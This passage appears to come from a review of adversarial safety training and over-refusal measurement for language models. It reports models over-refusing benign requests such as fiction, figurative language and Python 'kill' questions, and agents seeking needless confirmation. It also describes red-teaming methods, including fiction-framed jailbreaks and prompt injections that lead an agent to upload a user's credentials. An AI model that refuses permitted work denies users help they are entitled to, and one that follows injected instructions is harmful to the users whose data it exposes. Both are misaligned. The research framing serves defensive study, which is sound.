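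Across ten test conditions, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Refusals of WildChat requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. The team counted nonsense as well as refusals, which matters because the method can produce either.

Liu and colleagues describe circuit breakers as preserving capability but having limited effect on safety, which is accurate for Qwen2.5 7B but understates the method's effect on Llama 3.1 8B. On WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts, Qwen's ASR barely moved, from 0.303 to 0.297, while Llama's fell from 0.237 to 0.107. On Llama, circuit breakers also beat Self-RedTeam on the DAN prompts (0.050 against 0.213) and on HarmBench's rewritten prompts (0.105 against 0.138).

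After training with circuit breakers, Llama's compliance on XSTest was 0.936, slightly higher than before. However, the original recipe includes XSTest in its retain set, so this score may partly reflect what the model saw in training. On WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts, which the recipe does not include, compliance fell from 0.984 to 0.892.

### Whether the objective or the setup causes the collapse

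The table lists the main measurements of benign compliance. R2D2's Mistral version started from a model without chat training, so its "before" figures come from comparable chat models.

| Training | Model | Legitimate prompts | Before | After | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B | 40 blunt commands | 100% | 42.5% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B | 500 real requests | 98.0% | 89.4% | Zou and colleagues |
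| R2D2 | Llama 2 7B | Requests written by GPT-4 | 97.6% | 93.8% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| CAT | Gemma 2B | 40 blunt commands | 100% | 100% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| CAT | Phi-3 Mini | 40 blunt commands | 97.5% | 65% | Xhonneux and colleagues |
| LLM-LAT | Llama 3 8B | Requests written by GPT-4 | 100% | 99.8% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| LLM-LAT | Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 92.4% | 0.4% | Liu and colleagues |
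| LLM-LAT | Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak, benign half | 98.4% | 82.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| LLM-LAT | Qwen2.5 7B | XSTest | 94.8% | 55.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | 500 real requests | 97.8% | 93.8% | Zou and colleagues |

The objective alone cannot explain these results. CAT uses the same objective on Gemma and Phi-3, and both take the same test, yet one model lost no compliance and the other lost a third. LLM-LAT shows a similar split between Llama and Qwen. The setups differ in other ways, including the starting model, the benign data and the strength of the attack.

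But the objective makes the collapse possible, because all the protection for helpfulness comes from additions such as UltraChat or a limit on how far the model may change. If those additions are too weak, or don't resemble the requests the model is starting to refuse, nothing in training corrects the error.

The cause of the fall to 0.4% is less clear. The setup may have been poor, or the original LLM-LAT models might also have done badly on XSTest, for which their developers reported no score. The same model can score very differently on different tests, as the 0.4% and 82.4% for Llama 3.1 show. Self-RedTeam's much better XSTest score doesn't establish the cause either, because Self-RedTeam differs from LLM-LAT in its benign data and training method as well as its attacker's objective. A fair test would hold the model and the benign data fixed and change only what the attacker is rewarded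 for.

All these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2023 or 2024. Larger models may be better at telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones, which would make the crude rule less attractive.

### The case for searching for harm alone

A harmful answer can do much more damage than a needless refusal. A user who gets a needless refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a developer can't take back instructions that have already helped someone commit a crime. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues drew on the usage policies of four AI companies and excluded requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as writing encryption functions, which developers of security tools and of ransomware both need. If a model complies with one of the remaining requests, there is little doubt that it has failed.

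When the aim is only to discover failures, the attacker's objective can't cause over-refusal, because the defender doesn't change. The main concern is then how to divide a limited number of attacks. Suppose one in 5,000 attacks targeting harm would expose a serious failure, and a developer can run 10,000 attacks. If all of them target harm, the chance of missing the failure is (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 14%. If half target needless refusals instead, the chance rises to about 37%. Compute can limit the number of attacks, since 10,000 GCG attacks at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 GPU-hours.

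The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but trained attackers often repeat themselves, so the second 5,000 attacks may add less than calculated. A developer who already has good data on needless refusals, for example from user complaints, also loses less by searching for harm alone.

That harmful answers are worse than unhelpful ones is a weaker reason to attack harm alone when the attacks are then used for training. If harmful answers carry a very high weight, refusing everything again minimizes the loss. To counter this, a developer can keep the harm-only attacker and either reward the defender for helping or add benign prompts that closely resemble the successful attacks but come from another source.

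## Attacking harm while rewarding the defender for helping

When a developer keeps a harm-only attacker but also rewards the defender for helping with legitimate work, the defender usually receives harmful requests that the attacker has disguised and benign requests that are left unchanged. The developer rewards it for staying safe on the harmful requests and for being useful on the benign ones.

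The attacker disguises only harmful requests, so training doesn't search for benign requests that the defender would mistake for harmful ones. Suppose most successful attacks present a harmful request as research for a novel, and almost none of the benign requests mention novels. A defender that refused everything to do with novels would score well on both streams. It would also refuse real novelists, and training wouldn't correct this.

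### AdvGRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system of this kind, AdvGRPO. It is named after GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The defender's training maximizes the sum of two averages:

mean of (1 − A) over attacked harmful requests + mean of H over plain benign requests

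A is high when a reply achieves the harmful goal, and H is high when a reply helps with a benign one. GPT-4.1 acts as the judge. It grades each reply from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the goal (m), how harmful its content is (h) and how detailed it is (d). The two scores are then

- A = m(h + d)/200
- H = md/100

Half of each defender batch is harmful and half is benign, and the two rewards carry equal weight. A defender that refuses everything earns 1 on the harmful half and 0 on the benign half, so it gets half the maximum reward. In the earlier notation, λ is 1/2, although training also rescales each reward separately before combining them.

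To score well on H, the defender must do more than avoid refusing. Gibberish in reply to a benign request can earn the maximum under Liu and colleagues' reward, but it earns close to nothing here. A can reward deflections less than flat refusals. If the judge considers a detailed, harmless reply a full match for the harmful goal, A is 0.5 and the defender earns half of what a flat refusal would earn. A deflection avoids this penalty only if the judge rates it as a poor match.

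The team trained the defender, Qwen2.5 7B, against two attackers, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The harmful goals came from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and the benign requests came from the plain benign examples in WildJailbreak. The attacker first trained alone, then attacker and defender took turns training for ten steps each. When both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

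| Test | Before | With 7B attacker | With 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ASR | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful half, ASR | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, ASR | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest, ASR | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak, benign half, compliance | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, compliance | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

General ability hardly changed. MMLU scores, for example, stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's.

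### Whether a stronger attacker buys safety with refusals

The defender trained against the 14B attacker was the safer of the two trained defenders on all four harmful test sets. But it refused 28 of WildJailbreak's 250 adversarial benign prompts, compared with 11 for the other trained defender and two for the original model.

Moving to a larger attacker also lost more benign compliance for each point of ASR reduction. On WildJailbreak, training against the 7B attacker cut the ASR by 54.2 points and benign compliance by 3.6 points, a ratio of about 15 to one. Moving from the 7B to the 14B attacker cut the ASR by another 10.5 points and compliance by another 6.8 points, a ratio of only about 1.5 to one.

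A developer might still accept that tradeoff. With the combined loss λa + (1 − λ)b, the 14B version is better whenever λ is above about 0.39, which includes the case where the two errors count equally. In practice, though, requests that look like jailbreaks may be mostly innocent. If one in ten of them is harmful, the 14B version is better only if a harmful answer is at least six times as bad as a needless refusal.

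This comparison depends on one training run per attacker. Chance in the choice of test prompts would not usually produce a gap as large as 17 prompts, but training runs also vary by chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their full recipe in 300-step runs with three random seeds, but reported compliance for those runs only on XSTest. It averaged 95.6% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the 14B run's 93.6% could easily be noise.

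If compliance on WildJailbreak varied as little as that, a gap of 6.8 points between two runs would be unusual. But if it varied as much as the ASR on WildJailbreak's harmful half, which had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the same seeds, the gap would be unremarkable. The two runs may also have stopped at different stages, because the team kept the version of the defender from when the attacker's success leveled off.

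The repeated runs give a weak hint that the trade-off is real. The team also tested three reduced versions of the recipe, including one in which the attacker started without its separate training. All three produced defenders with a higher average ASR on HarmBench and slightly higher compliance on XSTest than the full recipe did. But compliance rose by at most 1.3 points, less than it varied between runs.

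The evidence better supports the idea that refusals depend on the form of the attacks. AdvGRPO's attacker mostly presented harmful requests as scenes from thrillers or crime novels, while the benign requests in training were not disguised this way. After training, the defender complied less often with WildJailbreak's long, suspicious-looking benign prompts, but almost as often as before with XSTest's short, direct ones. Llama trained with LLM-LAT showed the reverse pattern. In both cases, the model may have learned to refuse prompts that resembled the harmful requests in its training data.

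Bullwinkel and colleagues also tracked H on held-out benign prompts throughout training, and it stayed high in every run. If those prompts were plain, like the ones in the training data, H would not have shown whether the defender was increasingly refusing disguised benign prompts.

### CHASE

*CHASE* identifies "defender utility collapse" as one of two failures that destabilize simple adversarial training. The other is an attacker that wins by abandoning the harmful intent of its seed. The paper's remedy uses legitimate requests only at the end, as examples to imitate.

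In the first stage, the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, trains with GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had already worked against it. Complying earns 0. Refusing earns

0.55 + 0.45Q

where Q, between 0 and 1, is a judge's rating of the refusal. Good reasons make up 70% of Q, and pointing the user toward something constructive makes up 30%. Even the worst refusal earns 0.55, so the defender always does better by refusing.

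The team left benign prompts out of this stage because the original model already answered them well. GRPO learns from differences among replies to the same prompt, so it learns almost nothing when all the replies are good. This reasoning holds at the start of training, but not if the model begins to over-refuse. Some replies to a benign prompt would then be refusals and others would be answers, and GRPO would favor the answers. AdvGRPO also learns nothing from a group of replies with identical scores, yet it keeps benign prompts in every defender batch.

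The same lack of variety weakened the safety training. The original model refused nearly all the plain harmful requests and complied with nearly all the rewrites, so the replies within most groups had similar scores. After the first stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none.

The second stage makes those refusals consistent. The team sampled many of the defender's replies to each rewrite and kept the best refusal. If the defender never refused, another model wrote the refusal. They then trained the defender to imitate these refusals, its own refusals of the plain harmful requests, and helpful answers from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. *CHASE* says the three were mixed in equal parts, which means two refusals for every helpful answer, but it also says the ratio of harmful to benign examples was one to one.

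The team measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal as 0 and any other reply by how specific and convincing its harmful content is. Across five attack methods that the defender had not trained on, the average score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The defender also refused none of 100 held-out Alpaca prompts.

That last result is weak evidence of preserved helpfulness, since the benign training examples came from the same collection. On XSTest the defender answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts. The team did not report a score for the original model, but Liu and colleagues measured 92.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The refusals were concentrated in certain types of prompt, with 25 prompts in each:

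| Type of safe prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Homonyms, such as "killing" a Python process | 44% |
| Real group, nonsensical discrimination | 44% |
| Nonsensical group, real discrimination | 40% |
| Safe targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

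*CHASE* defends this pattern on the grounds that its attacker learned to hide harmful requests in stories and role-play, as most human jailbreakers do, so a defender that distrusts fiction blocks a common method of attack. It also notes that Röttger and colleagues thought refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings might be worthwhile if that eliminated simple jailbreaks.

This policy is reasonable for some products, but it explains only some of the refusals in the table. The defender also refused most prompts that used figures of speech or asked about Python processes, and neither type involves a fictional scenario. The team acknowledges that the defender judges requests by their framing instead of the user's intent.

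Their experiment could have tested whether the attacks caused the defender to refuse fictional prompts. They trained a second defender in the same way, but on attacks from PAIR. It was less robust, with a 28.6% reduction in the average StrongREJECT score. The comparison covers only safety, so it doesn't show whether the second defender also answered more of XSTest's fictional prompts, which would have pointed to the attacks as the cause.

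The defender's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, a larger loss than either estimate for R2D2. Most of the drop came from mathematics, science and the humanities, while scores for coding and information extraction changed little. Distrust of fiction does not explain the worse answers in mathematics, but the second stage may have caused part of the drop, because it trains the model to imitate Alpaca's answers, which are often short and were written by an older model.

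Freezing the original weights did not prevent any of this, because the small add-on that holds the new training still affects the answer to every prompt, including benign ones. Two more rounds of attack and defense reduced the average StrongREJECT score further, to 0.115, but the team reported no helpfulness results for those stronger defenders.

### Agents that have a task to finish

When the defender is an agent that uses tools, developers can put the attack and the legitimate work in the same episode. GPT-Red, the OpenAI attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained, learned mostly from existing tasks of this kind, such as searching the web, handling email or writing code. One round of its training on indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions sit in material that the agent reads, goes as follows:

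1. The defender starts on a user's task and calls a tool, for example to open a web page.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data, and permission to edit one part of what the tool returns.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack, with a reward of zero, if it changes anything that a real adversary could not control.
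5. The defender continues its task with the edited material in front of it.
6. Graders check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
7. Training updates both models.

A defender that stops working whenever something looks suspicious resists the attack but loses the reward for finishing the task. Developers also don't need a separate set of benign prompts, because every attacked episode already contains a legitimate request.

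Neither check is enough on its own. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks how much an item in Apple's accounts changed over a year. GPT-5.3-Codex gives the right figure, but it also follows an instruction planted in a search result and uploads the user's credentials. A test of task completion alone would count this as a success. GPT-5.6 gives the same figure and ignores the planted instruction.

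The attacker still earns nothing for making the defender abandon a task or for making legitimate material look like an attack. A software project's setup guide, for example, tells the reader to run certain commands, and a user who asks an agent to install the project wants the agent to run them. An agent that ignored all instructions in files would fail that user, but it would lose reward in training only if enough of the ordinary tasks depended on such instructions.

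Agents can also over-refuse in milder ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test for "unnecessary confirmation-seeking", in which an agent avoids a task by asking for permission it does not need. This behavior would lower the agent's task completion rate but would not appear in a count of outright refusals.

Finished tasks are an ambiguous measure, though, because an agent can fail through lack of skill as well as excess caution. Comparing the same tasks with and without an attack partly separates the two causes. If an agent finishes 80% of tasks normally but 60% when the material contains an attack that it resists, lack of skill at the original tasks cannot explain the 20-point drop.

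### The content-policy tasks

GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, in which the attacker steers a conversation toward help that OpenAI's content policy forbids. A rubric scores how close the defender's output comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe version of the answer.

As in other harm-only games, a useful safe answer cannot score better than a refusal. The conversation may have begun with a legitimate request, such as help with debugging software, but the defender gets no credit under the rubric for finishing it. Any protection against over-refusal has to come from other training tasks.

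OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 made a clear gain against prompt injection, but that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, resisted jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had less training on content-policy jailbreaks and contributed only prompt injections to GPT-5.6's training, so the jailbreak result does not show that the harm rubric is at fault.

### IH-Challenge

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's message, so there may be no separate user task to finish. The defender's reward then needs another way to discourage over-refusal. GPT-Red's tasks of this type extend a dataset from *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), built at OpenAI to teach the instruction hierarchy.

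The hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions. The system message comes first, followed by the developer, the user and the output of tools. Guo and colleagues define it by narrowing down a set of acceptable replies. Let B₀ contain every possible reply, and let Cᵢ contain the replies that satisfy the i-th source, counting from the highest priority. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

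The defender should therefore follow a lower-priority instruction whenever it is compatible with all higher-priority ones. Under this definition, a needless refusal violates the hierarchy just as leaking a secret does. If the developer includes a password in their message and says it is not confidential, the defender should give it to a user who asks.

During training, an attacking model with fixed weights tries messages on the current defender and revises them based on the results. A short program then grades the defender's final reply. The defender passes some tasks if it refuses, such as keeping a PIN secret, but fails others, such as producing valid JSON that contains the word "kiwi".

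The dataset also has a group of anti-over-refusal tasks, in which the attacker rewrites benign requests to look forbidden and the defender fails if it refuses. With these tasks included, training covers the border from both sides. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on different mixtures and averaged the results over several evaluations. Higher is better in every column:

| Training tasks | Resisting conflicting instructions | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
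|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| No anti-over-refusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| No anti-over-refusal or single-rule tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Without the anti-over-refusal tasks, the model's safety rose by 1.7 points and its helpfulness fell by 16. This is better evidence than AdvGRPO's two runs that a model can become safer by refusing more, because the team deliberately changed the mixture of tasks and measured both safety and helpfulness. There is only one result for each mixture, so the small gain in safety could be noise, but the loss of helpfulness is probably too large to be explained that way.

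Removing the single-rule tasks as well (third row) restored most of the lost helpfulness. Several of those tasks require the model to protect a PIN, a password or a system message, which it can easily do by refusing. This suggests that a developer can recover helpfulness either by removing tasks that a model can pass by refusing or by adding tasks where refusing fails. Adding tasks worked better here, since the full mixture scored at least as well as the smallest one in every column.

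GPT-5-Mini-R, the model trained on the full mixture, also resisted human attackers better than the original model did. The team hired 127 workers to attack both models and offered bounties for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one.

On benign versions of the dataset's own tasks, the trained model's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00, which is unsurprising after training on similar examples. The benign version of Tensor Trust, a separate password-protection test, is more informative, and the score on it barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90. But a model can become less useful without refusing more often. A measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on everyday questions fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

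### GPT-5.6's robustness and its missing over-refusal figure

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which also trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, while human red-teamers did so in 13%.

GPT-5.6 resists most of GPT-Red's attacks. Direct injections succeed against Sol 0.05% of the time. One family of direct attacks imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

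Indirect injections remain more dangerous than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% for the small Luna, from an August update to the system card. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct attacks. In the original July card, which covers an older set of known attacks, OpenAI gives Sol a score of 0.910 on attacks through search and function calls, up from 0.697 for GPT-5.4.

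Many of these tests use GPT-Red or attacks from its training, so they partly measure how well GPT-5.6 learned to resist one particular attacker. To address this, Wallace and colleagues hold out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6's success rate on the held-out sets was above 50% and reached 89% on some. It also resisted every attack in a public collection written by people, except one that the grader had marked wrongly. However, that collection is fixed, and its writers were attacking earlier models.

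None of these figures measures how the gain in robustness affected helpfulness. Wallace and colleagues say they evaluated GPT-5.6 for over-refusal, but they report no figure for it, and their evaluation appendix describes only attack benchmarks. In its announcement, OpenAI recognizes that a model can appear safer by refusing more. It reports that it ran targeted over-refusal tests and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it also gives no number. The system card's robustness chapter reports only resistance to attacks. The over-refusal scores in *IH-Challenge* are for GPT-5-Mini-R, a smaller and older model with different training, so they cannot be used in place of GPT-5.6's.

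OpenAI's statement may well be right, since rewarding the defender for finishing tasks directly discourages refusal. But if stronger one-sided attackers do push defenders toward refusing, the effect would matter most with GPT-Red. A useful figure would be the share of legitimate tasks that GPT-5.6 completes when the material contains harmless instructions that resemble an injection.

Safeguards outside the model can also make it less helpful to users. OpenAI reports that Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can get in the way of benign users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Tests of the model without its safeguards would not detect this problem.

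The system card doesn't give a combined score for harm and helpfulness in its prompt-injection results, but it does give one for a test of accidental damage, in which an agent has to complete a difficult task without overwriting the user's data. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Sol on avoiding damage alone (0.88 versus 0.83), but both scored 0.44 on avoiding damage and also completing the task correctly. In roughly two-fifths of the tasks, Sol protected the data but did not do the job correctly, and we can't tell from the score how often this was because of caution.

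## Attacking helpfulness alone

To measure over-refusal, a developer needs legitimate requests that the defender is likely to refuse, which are rare in ordinary conversations. A helpfulness-only attacker searches for these requests. In the earlier notation, it tries to raise b, the probability that the defender refuses a benign request, and ignores a, the probability of a harmful answer.

Most versions of the search have the same steps:

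1. Start from a seed prompt, which can be harmful or benign.
2. Rewrite it so that it looks dangerous but is safe to answer.
3. Check that the rewrite is harmless, and discard it if it is not.
4. Send it to the defender and score the refusal.
5. Keep the prompts with the highest scores, and use them as new seeds if the search continues.

### Why the harmlessness check is the weak point

A refusal is much weaker evidence of a successful attack on helpfulness than a harmful answer is of a successful attack on harmlessness, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the request was harmless. Harmful requests are the easiest way to get refusals, so the search will favor any that get past the check for harmlessness.

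Suppose 1.8% of the prompts that pass the check are in fact harmful, and the defender refuses 90% of those but only 2% of the harmless ones. The harmful share of the refused prompts is then

(0.018 × 0.9) / (0.018 × 0.9 + 0.982 × 0.02) ≈ 45%.

If the defender improves and refuses only 0.5% of harmless prompts, the share rises to 77%. A developer can therefore put less trust in a collection of refused prompts as the defender improves.

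The 1.8% is an estimate of the share of OR-Bench prompts that are toxic. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic seeds in each of ten categories and rewrite each seed as five prompts. The early rewrites often moved the crime into a film or added a word like "legal", so the team told the model to avoid both. Three models voted on whether the prompts were safe. Judged against expert labels, the vote passed 16% of toxic prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. The 1.8% follows from these rates if one rewrite in ten was toxic, which the team treats as an upper limit.

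That is a small share of 80,000 prompts, but it comes to about 1,450, which is more than OR-Bench's entire hard subset of roughly 1,000 prompts. Each prompt in that subset was refused by at least three of the largest or newest models. Models refuse toxic prompts far more often than safe ones, so much of the subset could be toxic even if few prompts in the full collection are.

A user study supports this suspicion. In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 20 volunteers a tenth of the hard subset, and the majority judged about half of those prompts harmful. Many of the prompts were ambiguous. Nearly all the volunteers objected to a request for ways to express controversial opinions online while avoiding detection, though a dissident might have a good reason to ask. The volunteers split evenly on another prompt in the study, about making a replica university degree as a prop.

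The volunteers' judgments aren't definitive either. Cui and colleagues found that human workers labeled prompts less accurately than the three models did, because the workers often lacked the relevant expertise. In another study, described below, three language-processing practitioners rated 93% of OR-Bench prompts safe, though they could also choose "debatable" and may not have focused on the hard subset. Even so, the disagreement is wide enough that an over-refusal score depends partly on whose idea of "harmless" the test uses.

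### EVOREFUSE's search

OR-Bench's rewriting model gets no feedback from the models it is trying to provoke. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, use that feedback to guide an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies prompts, combines the best ones and keeps what works. One round goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the current prompt using several strategies. Some add a misleading context, such as an imaginary scenario, while others add sensitive words or extreme emotion.
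2. GPT-4o gives a reason why each rewrite is harmless. Acting as a judge, it then reads the prompt and the reason and discards prompts it considers unsafe.
3. The search takes the four best rewrites, and GPT-4o combines pairs of them into two new prompts, which go through the same check.
4. The best prompt x′ from this round replaces the current prompt x with probability min(1, exp((F(x′) − F(x))/τ)).

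F is the fitness score. A better prompt always replaces the current one, and a slightly worse one sometimes does, which helps the search escape dead ends. As the search continues, τ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so worse prompts become less likely to replace the current one.

To calculate F, the team samples ten replies from the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, and averages

log p(refusal | y) + (λ/T) log p(y | x), with λ = 0.03.

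Here y is a reply and T is its length in tokens. A small classifier supplies the first term, which is high when the reply looks like a refusal. The second term is high when Llama assigns high probability to the words it produces.

Wu and colleagues derive this score from a lower bound on the log-probability of refusal:

log p(refusal | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) + log p(refusal | x, y)] + H

H is the entropy of the replies, a measure of how varied they are. The team treats H as a constant and drops it. But if the replies are sampled from the model itself, the average of log p(y | x) is exactly −H, so the two cancel and only the refusal term remains. The confidence term is therefore better understood as an added preference for confident refusals than as part of the bound. The team reports that its prompts draw more confident refusals than earlier test sets do, as one would expect from a search that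 selects for confidence.

The harmlessness check is lenient. The judge's instructions describe the prompts as the work of highly trained workers, state that the vast majority are harmless, and tell the judge not to assume a prompt is harmful unless it is certain. This leniency has some justification, since GPT-4o might otherwise label harmless prompts unsafe, which is the error under study. But it also makes it easier for a harmful prompt with a plausible excuse to pass.

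The imaginary scenarios are the most worrying case, because a working method for a crime is no safer in a story. GPT-4o first makes the request harmful, then invents a setting that supposedly makes it harmless. In a single round of rewriting on XSTest prompts, this strategy drew refusals 20% of the time, more than any other. But Cui and colleagues told their model to avoid fictional framing, and the attackers in AdvGRPO and *CHASE* used it to disguise harmful requests.

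Used alone, six of the nine strategies drew refusals between 5% and 12% of the time, about as often as Llama refused unmodified XSTest prompts. Repeated selection raised the refusal rate to 33% after one full round and 72% after five.

### The 582-prompt test set

The team ran the search on 800 instructions from TRIDENT-Core, a safety dataset, and kept 582 prompts after a final safety filter. They compared the result, EVOREFUSE-TEST, with earlier collections on nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

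An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) produced PHTest, one of the earlier collections, in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*. Their method tailors prompts to a particular model and controls their content, using the model's gradients to search for wording that makes refusal more likely. Another collection, SGTest, covers refusals specific to Singaporean culture. For a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues also ran PHTest's method on the TRIDENT-Core instructions.

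| Test set | Average refusal rate, nine models | Refusal rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 8% | 13% | 97% |
| OR-Bench | 12% | 5% | 93% |
| PHTest | 12% | 8% | 86% |
| SGTest | 13% | 14% | 94% |
| PHTest's method on TRIDENT-Core | 19% | 7% | 90% |
| EVOREFUSE-TEST | 35% | 65% | 93% |

The average refusal rate on EVOREFUSE-TEST is 85% higher than on the next-best set. Part of this gap comes from Llama, the model the search attacked. Without Llama, the rate is still about 53% higher, so the prompts transfer to other models. Claude 3.5, for example, refused 74% of them.

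The three practitioners rated 5% of the prompts debatable and 2% unsafe. Even if the models had refused all of these, they would still have needlessly refused about 28% of the set. This assumes the practitioners were right about the rest, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the line between safe and unsafe is partly subjective.

### The words that trigger refusals

Wu and colleagues then measured how strongly each word in a prompt affected Llama's tendency to refuse. Words associated with wrongdoing, such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud", had the most influence. In a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode" with flavor, those two words strongly affected Llama's response, while the mention of cake had little effect. Llama complied once the team replaced them with "bold" and "burst".

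The word swaps are the better evidence because they show that changing the prompt changes the model's behavior. However, the team wrote them by hand for only a few examples. The list of influential words partly reflects the search, which deliberately adds sensitive words. Even so, the finding fits the "refusal triggers" that Xue and colleagues describe and support with evidence from models' behavior and internal representations.

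These words had most of their influence in Llama's first 15 layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the early layers are critical to the decision to refuse, and that the model relies on a shortcut instead of processing the whole request.

### Two other ways to search

ORFuzz adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs. It sorts its starting inputs, called seeds, into eight safety categories, concentrates on the seeds and rewriting strategies that have worked best so far, and uses a reasoning model to improve the rewriting instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning but were not satisfied with the results.

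The reward for each prompt is

r = (p_over − p_toxic + 1)/2

where p_over is the estimated probability of a safety-related refusal and p_toxic is the estimated probability that people would consider the prompt toxic. The search can therefore trade harmlessness for refusals. A prompt that the defender always refuses but that has a 50% chance of being toxic earns 0.75, while a perfectly harmless prompt that it refuses 40% of the time earns only 0.70. The team counts a prompt as a success only if p_toxic is below 0.5, which still admits many doubtful ones.

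A judge trained on the volunteers' labels estimates p_toxic. It matched the volunteers much better than GPT-4o did, with an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.86 compared with 0.63. The judge's score is probably too high, because the team split the data by pairs of prompt and reply. Each prompt appeared with replies from five models, so most prompts in the test data had probably appeared in training too.

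Across five models, 6.98% of ORFuzz's prompts succeeded, compared with 1.91% for OR-Bench's method and 0.40% for asking a strong model to write such prompts. ORFuzz's rate ranged from 16% on Llama 3.1 8B to 1.3% on Phi-3.5.

The team then collected 1,855 prompts that at least three of the five models had refused. Ten models refused 63.56% of them on average. This figure is partly a result of the selection, because five of the ten were the models used to choose the prompts, which guaranteed an average of about 60% on those five.

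*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets language models against each other to produce prompts. A generator writes a prompt that looks unsafe, a discriminator classifies it as safe or unsafe, and the generator revises it in response. The prompt is kept only if at least one model from a pool refuses it and a final model classifies it as benign. This produced about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. In the team's own comparison, models refused 40.5% of them, compared with 14.0% for PHTest, 12.1% for XSTest and 6.2% for OR-Bench.

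People checked the 1,100 test prompts against a looser standard than harmlessness. They kept prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. For some of these, the best reply may cover only the innocent reading.

### Scores of newer models

Fixed collections of prompts become easier as models improve. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Llama 3 70B refused 37.7% of prompts and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%.

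Over-refusal has not disappeared, though. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests. The requests come in groups of three that set the same task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target (one where the knowledge could help or harm). Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

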